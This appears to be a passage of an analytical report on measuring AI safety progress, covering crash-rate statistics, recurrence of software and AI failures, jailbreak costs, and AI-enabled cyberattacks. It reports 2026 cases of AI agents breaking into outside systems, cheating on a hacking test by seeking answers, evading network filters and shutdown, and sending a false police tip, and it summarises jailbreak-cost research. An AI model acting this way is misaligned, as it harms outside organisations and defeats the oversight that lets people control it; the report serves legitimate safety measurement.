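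The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. The reduction ranged from 35% in San Francisco to 76% in Phoenix, except in Austin, where the rate was 4% higher on a small sample. IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company. For Cruise, it counted 50 police-reportable crashes but had no mileage data.

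The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out two limitations of the IIHS study. Waymo's driverless cars didn't use freeways during the study period, and they often drive empty, so fewer people can be injured in a crash.

These studies show that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers do. The evidence is much weaker for the learning-curve forecast, which compares robotaxis now with robotaxis a few years ago. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over Waymo's first 7.14 million driverless miles, to October 2023. The rate for all miles through June 2026 is higher, at 0.67. But the early rate comes from only about three crashes, so the true rate could have been anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.2, and Waymo has also expanded into new cities. Waymo's rate was 85% lower than that of human drivers in the early study and 82% lower in the latest data, which is practically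 no change.

Over the same period, driverless mileage grew 38-fold. On a learning curve with b = 0.32, that growth would have cut the rate by about two thirds. Waymo's project began in 2009, so its total experience grew less than 38-fold, and a smaller fall would fit the curve. Even so, its injury-crash record supports the claim that robotaxis started out safer than people more strongly than the claim that they have become safer since.

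Mengesha and colleagues find that the rate across all US companies fell from 9.4 incidents per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025, and put a 91% weight on "mitigating". Some of that fall may come from a change in reporting rules. IIHS explains that companies had to report even minor incidents, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot, until an amendment took effect in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues don't adjust for this. They also estimated the 2025 mileage by scaling up Waymo's miles using the average of two figures for its share of the industry, 49% and 68%. Using only one of those shares would put the 2025 rate at about 4.4 or 7.5.

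### Choosing a denominator

Chatbots and agents have no obvious equivalent of the mile. The main candidates suit different harms:

| Denominator | Suited to | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Harms that build up in one person, such as dependence | Ignores how much each person uses the system |
| Conversations | Harmful advice or replies | Gives a two-line exchange the same weight as one lasting weeks |
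| Tasks | Failures of agents doing defined jobs | Tasks may become longer, with more chances to fail in each |
| Agent-hours | Agents that run unattended for long periods | A faster agent takes more actions in an hour |

Suppose a company's incidents rise from 100 to 200 in a year in which its users double, conversations quadruple and agent-hours grow tenfold. Incidents per user haven't changed, incidents per conversation have halved, and incidents per agent-hour have fallen by 80%. All three rates are correct, so an analyst who picks the denominator after seeing the data can choose the conclusion. Analysts should fix the denominator in advance.

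The best unit of exposure is usually the one in which the harm can occur. For a chatbot that encourages self-harm, this is a conversation in which the user raises the subject, which Mengesha and colleagues tried to count. Tokens are a worse unit because incidents per token can fall when models use more tokens, even if their answers are no safer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, can use vastly more tokens for small gains in performance.

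Santoro finds the same difficulty in hospitals, which could divide harm to patients by the number of AI outputs, clinician decisions made in response to AI recommendations, or patient visits in which AI is active. One hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs that no clinician sees, so the rate per output would look far lower than the others. Santoro adds that none of these rates would show whether AI caused the harm, which would require a comparison with care given without AI.

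Even a well-chosen denominator can hide improvement if people move to riskier uses. Imagine a service where ordinary chats cause 1 incident per million and agent tasks cause 20. In the first year, 95% of uses are chats and 5% are agent tasks, so the overall rate is 1.95 per million. The company then makes both kinds of use 30% safer, while agent tasks grow to 20% of the total:

| | Chats | Agent tasks | Share of agent tasks | Overall rate per million |
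|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1.0 | 20 | 5% | 1.95 |
| Second year | 0.7 | 14 | 20% | 3.36 |
| Second year, with first-year shares | 0.7 | 14 | 5% | 1.37 |

The overall rate rises by 72% even though every use has become safer. Applying the second year's rates to the first year's mix of uses, as in the last row, recovers the 30% improvement. A shift towards safer uses would lower the overall rate and make a service appear to be improving when it wasn't.

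Crash rates also depend on where people drive. In Waymo's figures, human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. An average driver who moved half of their Phoenix driving to San Francisco would more than double their crash rate without driving any worse. Waymo can adjust for this because it knows where its cars go. AI companies could similarly publish incident rates by type of use, but if they publish only a single total for all uses, nobody outside the company can adjust it.

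### How many incidents a trend needs

Chance sets a limit on what any rate can show. If incidents occur independently, the uncertainty in a comparison between two periods depends on the number of incidents in each, n1 and n2. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio of the two rates is approximately

√(1/n1 + 1/n2)

If two periods have the same number of incidents, but exposure grew enough for the rate to fall by 30%, each period needs about 60 incidents for a 95% confidence interval to exclude no change. With n incidents in each period, 1.96 × √(2/n) must be smaller than 0.357, the absolute value of the natural logarithm of 0.7.

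Sixty incidents are enough if the observed fall is exactly 30%. But if the true fall is 30%, the observed fall will be smaller by chance about half the time, and the analyst will miss it. An analyst needs about 120 incidents in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 30% fall (80% power).

| Fall in the rate | Incidents in each period to exclude no change | Incidents in each period for 80% power |
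|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 690 | about 1,410 |
| 20% | about 155 | about 315 |
| 30% | about 60 | about 120 |
| 50% | about 16 | about 33 |

Many AI records fall short of these numbers. Abraham and colleagues calculated a rate for robotaxi incidents in California from media reports, which track the state's mandatory collision filings poorly. They describe the rate per mile as declining, but if it weren't changing, chance would produce a trend at least that steep about 27% of the time (p = 0.274). The 64 driverless crashes in the IIHS study would be barely enough to show a 30% fall in the crash rate, even if the next period had just as many crashes. Waymo's serious-injury crashes are rarer still, at about three in 271 million miles. That is clearly fewer than the 58 or so expected of human drivers, but at this rate Waymo would need over a billion miles in each period to show that the rate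 had halved.

Incidents often aren't independent, because one faulty update or criminal campaign can cause many at once. This further raises the number an analyst needs. If incidents typically came in groups of five with a common cause, the analyst would need about 300 in each period instead of 60.

The calculation also assumes that exposure is known exactly. If each period's exposure could instead be wrong by a factor of 1.5, as Mengesha and colleagues assumed for chatbots, that uncertainty alone would make any fall of less than about 44% indistinguishable from no change. No number of incident reports could then establish a 30% fall. That would require better usage figures from the companies.

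## Whether reported failures happen again

Incident rates show how much harm occurs, but not whether anyone learned from the failures people had already reported. Recurrence, the return of a failure type after someone has reported it and a fix was possible, tests that more directly. The count depends on how closely the new failure has to resemble the old one:

| Level | What has to match | Example with an AI system |
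|---|---|---|
| Identical failure | The same flaw or input, in the same product | The exact prompt from a report still gets a harmful answer |
| Variant | The same flaw in an altered form | The reported prompt no longer works, but a reworded version does |
| Shared root cause | Only the underlying cause | Hidden instructions in an email, rather than a CV, take over another company's agent |

A company that blocks each reported prompt could truthfully announce that no identical failure has recurred, even if variants continue. Classifying failures by root cause can instead overstate recurrence, because a cause as vague as "inadequate testing" would make almost every failure count as a repeat. Analysts therefore have to define the failure type before they count recurrences.

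### Software flaws that came back

Even an identical flaw can return after a proper repair. Stone (2022), of Google's Project Zero, which looks for unknown software flaws, traced one such case in Apple's Safari browser. Developers fixed the flaw completely in 2013 and added a test for it. In December 2016 a large reorganisation of the code undid the fix, and the flaw remained until January 2022, when developers fixed it again after attackers had exploited it. The 2013 test missed the revived flaw because it tried a different route to the flaw from the one now open. Retesting each new AI model on old failures could miss revived weaknesses in the same way.

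Sometimes a fix works but doesn't reach users. Beer (2022), also at Project Zero, described flaws affecting a graphics processor that the supplier had already fixed, but that still left Android phones from Samsung, Xiaomi, Google and others vulnerable. An attack using those flaws would have repeated a known failure.

Many zero-days are variants of previously disclosed flaws. Stone found that 25% of those detected in 2020 were variants. SC Media (2022) reported 9 of 18 for roughly the first half of 2022, and Stone (2023), in *The ups and downs of 0-days*, counted 17 of 41, or 41%, for the whole year. These are shares of detected attacks, not of patches, so they don't show how often patches fail, and thousands of other patches may have held.

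Memory-safety flaws are the best-documented example of a root cause that recurs. They let a program read or write memory that it shouldn't. In an out-of-bounds write, the program puts data outside the space reserved for it, and in a use-after-free, it keeps using memory it has already given up. MITRE, a US non-profit that classifies software flaws, lists both in *Stubborn Weaknesses in the CWE Top 25* (2023) among the 15 flaw classes that stayed in its annual top 25 from 2019 to 2023. In MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), out-of-bounds writes rank fifth and use-after-free seventh.

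Attackers still exploit memory-safety flaws. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 zero-days in 2025 and attributed about 35% of them to memory-safety problems. The yearly total of zero-days has stayed between 60 and 100 for several years, even though software companies eventually patched every flaw in the 2025 data.

SQL injection has had a known remedy for decades, but not every developer uses it. David C reports that the flaw has become rare on websites, yet it still ranks second in MITRE's 2025 list, behind cross-site scripting. Both can be true because MITRE ranks flaws recorded across all kinds of software, not successful attacks on websites. Charrier and colleagues also found SQL injection flaws in the networking and security appliances that businesses connect to the web.

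Rankings are a weak measure of recurrence because the order would stay the same if every class of flaw became half as common. Incomplete labelling can also distort the counts behind them. MITRE (2024) reports that the number of vulnerabilities labelled as out-of-bounds writes fell by over 2,000 in a year, possibly because government analysts had left many records unlabelled.

### How Android reduced a whole class of flaws

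Android, Google's phone operating system, shows that a class of flaws can become less common. Its developers recorded 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019 and 85 in 2022, according to Google figures cited by the security company ThreatDown. Google (2024) had counted 27 by September 2024 and projected 36 for the full year, which would be 84% fewer than in 2019. Memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 76% of all Android vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, put the share below 20% in 2025.

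The falling share of memory-safety flaws is useful because it partly controls for how hard researchers looked. If they had only spent less time examining Android, they should have found fewer flaws of other kinds too. Combining Google's counts and percentages suggests that the number of other flaws rose from about 70 in 2019 to about 114 in 2024, even though the total fell by about half. In 2023, when people reported unusually many vulnerabilities of all kinds, the number of memory-safety flaws rose slightly while their share kept falling.

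Google had already tried patching flaws one at a time, adding defences that made them harder to exploit, and searching for them automatically. It credits the decline mainly to Android's developers, who from about 2019 increasingly wrote new features in programming languages that prevent most memory errors, such as Rust. They left most of the old code in place, and it grew safer as people found and fixed its flaws. Google estimates that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code.

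In the earlier simple model of a changing product, this means reducing a, the number of flaws that new code adds each year. For the product that had settled at 80 flaws, cutting additions from 20 a year to 2 would leave about 12 flaws after ten years and eventually 8, whereas doubling repairs instead would leave 40.

Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust code has 0.2 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with about 1,000 in its older languages. The Rust estimate is based on one flaw, which developers caught before release, in about 5 million lines. Age alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large, though Rust code is newer and researchers have had less time to examine it.

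Memory safety flaws have persisted across the software industry despite a great many individual repairs. In Android, they declined steeply once developers removed the cause from most new code. OpenBSD's developers reduced the flaws they had inherited but did not lastingly reduce the ones that new code introduced. The AI equivalent of Android's change would be a training method or system design that makes a type of failure rare in new models before anyone reports an example.

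### Three measures of recurrence

The simplest measure is the share of incidents with an earlier reported match:

share of repeats = recurrences / all incidents in the same period

Stone's 17 of 41 is a share of this kind. Such a share can be misleading when the number of other incidents changes. Suppose a company has 100 incidents one year, 40 of them recurrences, and 50 the next, 30 of them recurrences. The share rises from 40% to 60%, although recurrences fall.

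The share also tends to rise as records accumulate, because each new incident has more old ones to match. Limiting the search to a fixed number of earlier years avoids this. Stone also counted only variants of zero-days that attackers had used in 2020 and 2021, and these made up more than 20% of the 2022 total.

A second measure is the time from the first report to the recurrence. SC Media quotes Stone as saying that attackers returned with variants of some 2021 zero-days 12 months after the originals were patched. Longer gaps would suggest that repairs last, but an average of the observed gaps can be misleading. Suppose that out of ten failure types, four recur within two years, after 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. In a later group of ten, only one recurs, after 3 months. The average gap falls from 7.5 months to 3, although nine types stayed fixed instead of six. The proportion of types that recur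 within a fixed time, such as a year, is a better measure.

Analysts also need consistent dates. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, note that the European Commission's template for serious incidents includes start, end and detection dates but doesn't formally define them. The end date could be when the company fixed the system or when the harm stopped.

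The measure closest to the two forecasts is the recurrence rate:

recurrence rate = recurrences / exposure in the same period

If use doubled between the two years in the earlier example, the recurrence rate fell by more than 60% even though the share of repeats rose. Under the learning-curve forecast, this rate should fall for both identical failures and root causes. Identical failures might also become rare under the software-like forecast, but the rate for root causes would show no lasting fall.

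### Variants in the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database has a separate category for repeated failures, called variants. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) define a variant as an incident that has the same causes as a known incident, produces similar harms and involves the same AI systems. They introduced the category because incident reports were coming in faster and one system can produce many similar failures. They also hoped to collect many inputs that had led to harm, which developers could use as safety tests.

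This definition is too narrow for measuring recurrence across an industry. If one company's chatbot encourages self-harm and a rival's later does the same for the same reason, the second case involves a different system, so it isn't a variant. The same cause can also produce different harms, as when hidden instructions make an agent leak a file one time and buy something another time. It's also unclear whether a company's next model counts as the same system, although recurrence in later models matters most for the forecasts.

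The definition is too broad in another way, because it doesn't require a variant to occur after the first report. A hundred harmful conversations on the day before anyone noticed the problem could all count as variants, even though none would be a recurrence.

Researchers could look for shared causes themselves, but according to Sidhu and colleagues, none of the database's several classification schemes covers all its entries. They also consider it an open problem whether repeated failures should count as one incident or many. News reports rarely contain enough detail to establish a cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides possible causes into system factors, such as training data; contextual factors, such as the tools an agent can use; and cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request. To tell these apart, investigators need activity logs,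 system documentation and information about the system's tools, which companies seldom publish.

### AI agents that reached outside systems in 2026

In 2026, AI companies disclosed a series of cases in which their agents had entered or contacted outside systems without authorization. The best known involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets and announced the break-in on 16 July. Its investigators believe that an agent driven by OpenAI's models, while taking a test of hacking skill, searched Hugging Face for the answers instead of solving the task, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Other disclosures followed. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) appeared on 5 August, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* covers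 several more cases.

Anyone following the news would have seen what looked like one repeat after another. The order of occurrence is different:

| Case | Occurred | Became public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during security tests | From April | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini models broke into three companies | May | By about the end of September |
| OpenAI's agents entered an Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | Late September |
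| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July |
| An OpenAI model in training contacted an outside chatbot | 20 September | Late September |

Four of the five cases were disclosed after the first public report, but only one occurred after it. The share of possible repeats is therefore 80% by date of disclosure and 20% by date of occurrence. In the four earlier cases, agents at three companies pursued tasks through outside systems, and the barriers meant to contain them failed or were missing. The companies had a similar weakness at about the same time, but they hadn't ignored a public warning, because there hadn't been one.

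A company can also learn from failures it hasn't made public. OpenAI took 84 days to notify the Australian agency, but whether a later failure counts as a recurrence depends on when OpenAI itself found out. If it knew about the June breach before 11 July and had time to act, the attack on Hugging Face was also a recurrence within the company.

The September case is the best candidate for a recurrence after a public report. It happened 66 days after Hugging Face's announcement and 25 days after OpenAI published an account of the breach. In that account, OpenAI said it was strengthening the isolation of its test environments, restricting internet access and increasing monitoring. Tom's Hardware reports that in September a model got around network filters during a training run. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic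 shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours.

This case could count as a variant of the July attack, since an OpenAI model again got past restrictions on its internet access. But this model was in training rather than taking a hacking test, and it contacted a public chatbot rather than breaking into a company's servers. It is harder to say whether the two cases share a root cause. In its technical report on the July attack, OpenAI found that it had inadvertently trained the models involved to cheat and to communicate with each other. If the September model had learned similar habits, the cause had persisted. If a gap in the filters was enough to explain the case, OpenAI may have repaired one barrier and missed another.

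It also matters whether a fix was in place. In a lawsuit filed on 16 November, California's attorney general says the September case followed what OpenAI called "security hardening", but no court has tested the allegations. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI replied that it had investigated the July breach in detail and then added ways to stop dangerous tasks and a round-the-clock response team. Some of these measures may have come too late for the September run. But a fix was possible by then, because OpenAI could have kept its most capable models offline or delayed the training.

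Anthropic's cases may belong to a different type. The company attributes them mainly to operational failure, because it had told the models they had no internet access when a configuration error had given it to them. Checking the configuration would prevent that failure but wouldn't stop a model that gets around working filters. All five cases match if the failure type is as broad as "an agent reaches an outside system without authorization", but under a narrower type the September case may match only the Hugging Face case, or none.

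How the type of failure is defined also matters for a case in Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). On 18 July, an Anthropic model practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. This happened two days after Hugging Face's announcement, too soon for a fix. The model used a form open to the public, so some analysts wouldn't count the case as unauthorized access.

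The public list of cases is also incomplete. According to California's complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but had told investigators of more than 80. The unpublished cases could include more recurrences, or most of them could date from before July.

### When better monitoring finds more repeats

Closer monitoring finds more AI failures, including repeats of known ones, just as it finds more software flaws. This could explain some of the large numbers reported in 2026. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Tom's Hardware reported that these include failed attempts and that the companies run hundreds of thousands of tests, so even a small rate of misbehaviour produces many cases.

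Suppose a known type of failure occurs 100 times in one year and the company detects 60% of cases. The next year it occurs 80 times, but better monitoring catches 90%. Recorded recurrences rise from 60 to 72 even though the failure became 20% less common. Automated monitoring still has plenty of room to improve. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

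Dating failures by when they happened removes part of the problem, because old cases found by a new search then count towards the earlier period. The company can also hold detection constant by running its new monitoring on stored records from the earlier year. In the example, it would find 90 of the first year's 100 failures and 72 of the second year's 80, which matches the true fall of 20%. This works only if the company kept detailed enough records and the new monitoring works equally well on old and new models.

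Counts for recent months also need correcting because failures can take months to come to light. The false tip in Philadelphia became public after 83 days. Transluce, an AI research lab, reported on 28 September that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website on 28 May and 9 June. If analysts count all the cases known today, the latest period will look too safe. They could instead count only cases that came to light within, say, 120 days of occurring, and wait that long before assessing the latest period.

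A recurrence rate could be calculated from searches like Anthropic's, which examined 141,006 test runs in which its models had internet access and found three break-ins, or about 2 per 100,000 runs. A second search of the same size, using the same methods on later models, would give a fair comparison. But even if it found no break-ins, that would be only modest evidence of improvement. With only three cases in total, there would be a one-in-eight chance of all of them falling in the first search even if the rate hadn't changed.

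Attempts are more common than successful break-ins, so they can reveal a change sooner. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, tried to get around boundaries about 85% less often than its predecessor, Opus 5, and that all its attempts were of low severity. If the company tested both models in the same way, better detection can't explain the fall. But Anthropic was measuring its own product, and the comparison covers only one change of model. The learning-curve forecast would gain more support if outside testers found that the reduction lasted through several later models and that successful break-ins also became rarer.

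## The cost and skill needed for a successful attack

Rerunning old failures tests whether a repair still works. To find out how hard the repair is to get around, evaluators can measure the minimum time, money and skill a successful attack takes. This measure suits deliberate misuse better than an incident rate does, because failed attacks are rarely recorded publicly.

An attack time such as "ten minutes" means little until the tester specifies the target, the attacker and the success criterion. The target includes the model, its safeguards and the type of harmful request. The attacker could be an expert with specialised software or a teenager with a search engine. The criterion might be one harmful answer or a universal jailbreak, which is a single technique that gets a model to answer harmful requests across a range of topics. If any of the three differs between two tests, the attack time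 can change even if the safeguards don't.

### Finding an attack and copying it

Discovering an attack usually costs far more than reusing it. If discovery costs D, each use costs R, and attackers use the method n times before it stops working, then

average cost per use = D/n + R

Suppose an expert takes seven hours to find a jailbreak and each use takes two minutes. If attackers use it 100 times, the average time per use, including the search, is about 6 minutes. If the developer blocks it after 10 uses, the average is 44 minutes. Blocking jailbreaks sooner therefore increases the average time per use, even if jailbreaks are just as easy to find.

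Copying a jailbreak also takes less skill than discovering one. A novice might never discover the jailbreak but could copy a published one for little more than R. A high discovery cost therefore protects against novices only if experts keep their methods private or developers block those methods quickly.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The best-known measurement comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable AI models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. For each model, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. Finding one took 10 minutes for the first model and over 7 hours for the second, roughly a 40-fold increase. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

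AISI credits several changes for this kind of progress, including better safety training, real-time monitoring of conversations, and more effort to find and fix universal jailbreaks. But its testers have found a universal jailbreak in every system they have examined. With these jailbreaks, the systems gave forbidden information about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would.

The 40-fold difference is partly due to the expert finding and applying an already public weakness in the first test but having to develop a new jailbreak in the second. This is still an improvement, since an attacker will use a public method if one works. However, the time needed could drop back to minutes if someone published the second jailbreak and the developer was slow to block it.

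The size of the increase is also uncertain, because it comes from one test of each model. Suppose testers are equally likely to find a jailbreak at any moment. If both models were equally hard to break, the second would take at least 42 times as long as the first in only about one in 43 trials. That makes some real increase likely, but under the same assumption a 95% confidence interval runs from almost no increase to about 1,600-fold. AISI also chose this pair as an example of progress. It doesn't name the models, so some of the difference may be between companies rather than generations.

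AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that testing whether a model will answer may not show the actual risk, because the test doesn't check whether the answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them. AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack.

### Where attacks remain cheap

Progress elsewhere has been much slower. AISI's experts jailbroke the same model much faster for other kinds of misuse than for biological misuse. Some safeguards cover only one subject, and requests with few legitimate uses are easier to block without frustrating ordinary users. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent models, while others took specialists many hours to jailbreak. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, puts the time needed to jailbreak the latest models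 from different companies at about 30 minutes to five hours.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest to protect. Their users can cheaply remove the training that makes a model refuse and switch off any separate monitoring. The developer can't repair copies already downloaded. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked for open-weight models of proteins, but that further training by a user might undo the protection.

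More capable models aren't necessarily better defended. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance. AISI concludes that safeguards depend mostly on how much effort and money developers put into them.

That conclusion fits parts of both forecasts. Aviation also became safer through investment, so an attack cost that rises where companies invest could be the start of a learning curve. But the industry as a whole will have a learning curve only if the other companies adopt the same protections. Unlike aviation accidents, attacks can be aimed at the least protected model, so the relevant cost for an attacker who needs a particular answer is the lowest among all the models that can give it.

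Strong safeguards on the best models can still give defenders time to prepare. AISI found in 2026 that leading open-weight models matched the cyber skills of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If a dangerous skill appears first in a well-defended closed model, defenders may therefore have about half a year before it appears in an open-weight model, whose safeguards can be removed.

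### Results from 2026

AISI had not listed a second trends report by late November 2026, so its comparison of biological jailbreaks has no direct successor. Its closest later result is for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. Six hours is much longer than AISI's experts needed for many requests with weaker safeguards in 2025, but the result can't be added to the biological comparison because the subject and model are different.

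To measure the cost in dollars, FAR.AI ran the same 1,500 attacks against four leading models in July 2026 (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). Software assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random from a set of 67 components, most adapted from public sources. An experienced tester chose the combinations for the other 500. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

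| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert-chosen attacks | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The $14,200 figure from *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) is a statistical lower bound based on a search that found nothing, so the true cost could be far higher.

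In these results, expertise helped against two of the four models and made no difference against the other two. An attack the expert chose was 12 times as likely as a random one to be a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, and 26 times as likely for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert mostly made better use of weaknesses that random search had also exposed.

The dollar figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so Timm and colleagues recommend using them to compare models rather than as actual prices. Their automated graders missed about 24% of successful attacks in a check against human judgments, so the counts are probably too low. More importantly, the researchers left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, so a model that resists all 1,500 attacks may still be vulnerable to a person or program that keeps adjusting the attack.

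GPT-5.5 may be an example. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks for it, although AISI's experts had found one in six hours. OpenAI's updates could explain the difference, or AISI's experts may have been more effective than a fixed list of attacks.

The two models that withstood attack support the learning-curve forecast for their developers. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement, and consider them far more robust than earlier versions. But methods that competitors had already described publicly could have prevented the other two models' failures, and attackers can still use those models.

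### Fixed and improving attackers

AI developers and attackers both improve, so a single series of attack costs can't show which side caused a change. Testers need one series in which the attacker's tools stay the same and another in which the attacker uses the best tools available at the time. Suppose they measure how long experts take to break two models:

| | With 2025 tools | With 2026 tools |
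|---|---|---|
| 2025 model | 10 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 2026 model | 20 hours | 5 hours |

With 2025 tools, the newer model takes 20 hours to break, twice as long as the older one, so its safeguards have improved. But real attackers switch to better tools. The 2026 tools are four times as fast, so attackers need only 5 hours, down from 10 in 2025. A developer could truthfully claim that its safeguards are twice as strong even though a successful attack now takes half as long.

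Another weakness of a series with fixed tools is that developers learn which attacks are in the test and can train their models to resist those without stopping variants. The cost in the test would then rise much more than the cost to a real attacker. A series with improving tools avoids this problem, but a fall in cost could mean either weaker safeguards or stronger attackers. Retesting old models with new tools, as in the top row of the table, helps distinguish between the two. Testers would have to arrange to keep access to the old models, because companies withdraw them.

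FAR.AI's data include a small fixed-tool comparison across generations. The expert-chosen attacks produced 10 universal jailbreaks on biological topics for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more, and random search found more overall. This looks like the trajectory of software security, with one weakness repaired and the rest still open. Anthropic's and OpenAI's previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, already had no universal jailbreaks in this test, so it can't show whether their successors are harder to attack. FAR.AI plans to revise its methods as attacks advance, and it could continue both series by also running the original 1,500.

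AISI's tests are closer to the series with improving attackers, since its experts can use new methods as they appear. So the rise in expert time from 10 minutes to 7 hours is better evidence for learning than the same rise on a fixed list would be. Under the software-like forecast, such a gain won't last once attackers find a new technique. In February 2026, AISI announced what may be such a technique, an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The learning-curve forecast gains support if developers can block this kind of attack and the expert time stays high across several later models, and loses support if each new method brings the time back to minutes. AISI breaks every system it tests, which fits both forecasts.

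### What bounties and exploit prices could add

Companies sometimes offer a bounty, a reward for reporting a weakness. Bounties can help show what an attack costs because many people with different skills can compete for them. If someone claims a $10,000 bounty for a universal jailbreak, finding it probably cost them less than that. If nobody does, the cost may be higher, but each searcher would have been willing to do less than $10,000 worth of work because they might not win. Someone who expects a one-in-five chance of winning should put in no more than about $2,000 worth of work. An unclaimed bounty is also weak evidence of a high cost if few skilled people knew about it.

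The number of bounties a company pays is less useful because, like any count of reported flaws, it depends on how many people are looking. A better measure would keep the success criterion fixed and raise the reward in steps until someone claims it. This would also test FAR.AI's estimates. If someone quickly claimed a $1,000 bounty for an attack on Claude Fable 5, that would show that skilled people can find one for much less than the $14,200 that FAR.AI's random search would need.

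Some people sell working attacks instead of reporting them. The price of an attack depends on demand as well as difficulty. If more criminals want access to a model, the price of a jailbreak can rise even though finding one is no harder. The price can also fall because defences have improved, since buyers will pay less for a jailbreak that the developer is likely to block within a day than for one that will work for months. To interpret a price, analysts would need to know how long the attack usually keeps working and whether the seller can sell it more than once.

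Bounties and exploit prices therefore work best as checks on expert tests. Safeguards have probably improved if experts take longer to find jailbreaks and larger bounties go unclaimed while the number of people trying holds steady.

### Attacks made with AI

In an attack on an AI system, the attacker makes a model do something its developer forbids. In an attack made with AI, the attacker uses a model as a tool, and the target may be an ordinary website or company network. The cost of attacks made with AI can fall even while models become harder to jailbreak.

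AISI has measured such a fall against a target that didn't change. It built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted route in, and asked models to take control of part of it. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the results:

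| OpenAI model | Result | Median time | Median cost of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every time | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in every run | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The cost fell by 61% from one version of Astra to the next. The dollar amounts are a poor guide to the cost of a real attack, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and no security team was watching the network. A configuration error also let the models start closer to the protected systems than AISI had intended. The simulated network was small and had no cloud services, unlike most organisations' networks. These conditions affect the comparison between the two versions less, because both faced the same network.

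Outside a test, an attacker may also have to get past the model's safeguards. Suppose getting past them costs a one-time $14,200, FAR.AI's lower bound for the two strongest models in its test, and each break-in then costs $168. A single break-in would cost $14,368, but a hundred would average $310 each. Safeguards would therefore deter a one-off attacker much more than a large campaign, unless the developer noticed the campaign and stopped it early.

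*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a website that tracks published reports of cyberattacks involving AI, shows how attackers' use of AI has changed. It separates cases in which AI carried out attack work fully or partly on its own from those in which it only assisted a person, for example by imitating a voice.

| Year | Reported attacks involving AI | AI did attack work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
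| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

According to the site, it counts what people noticed and wrote up, "which is not the same as what happened". It rates the evidence of AI use as confirmed in 146 of its 289 cases since 2023, and only 57 have two or more independent publishers. The shares are of attacks known or suspected to involve AI, not of all cyberattacks.

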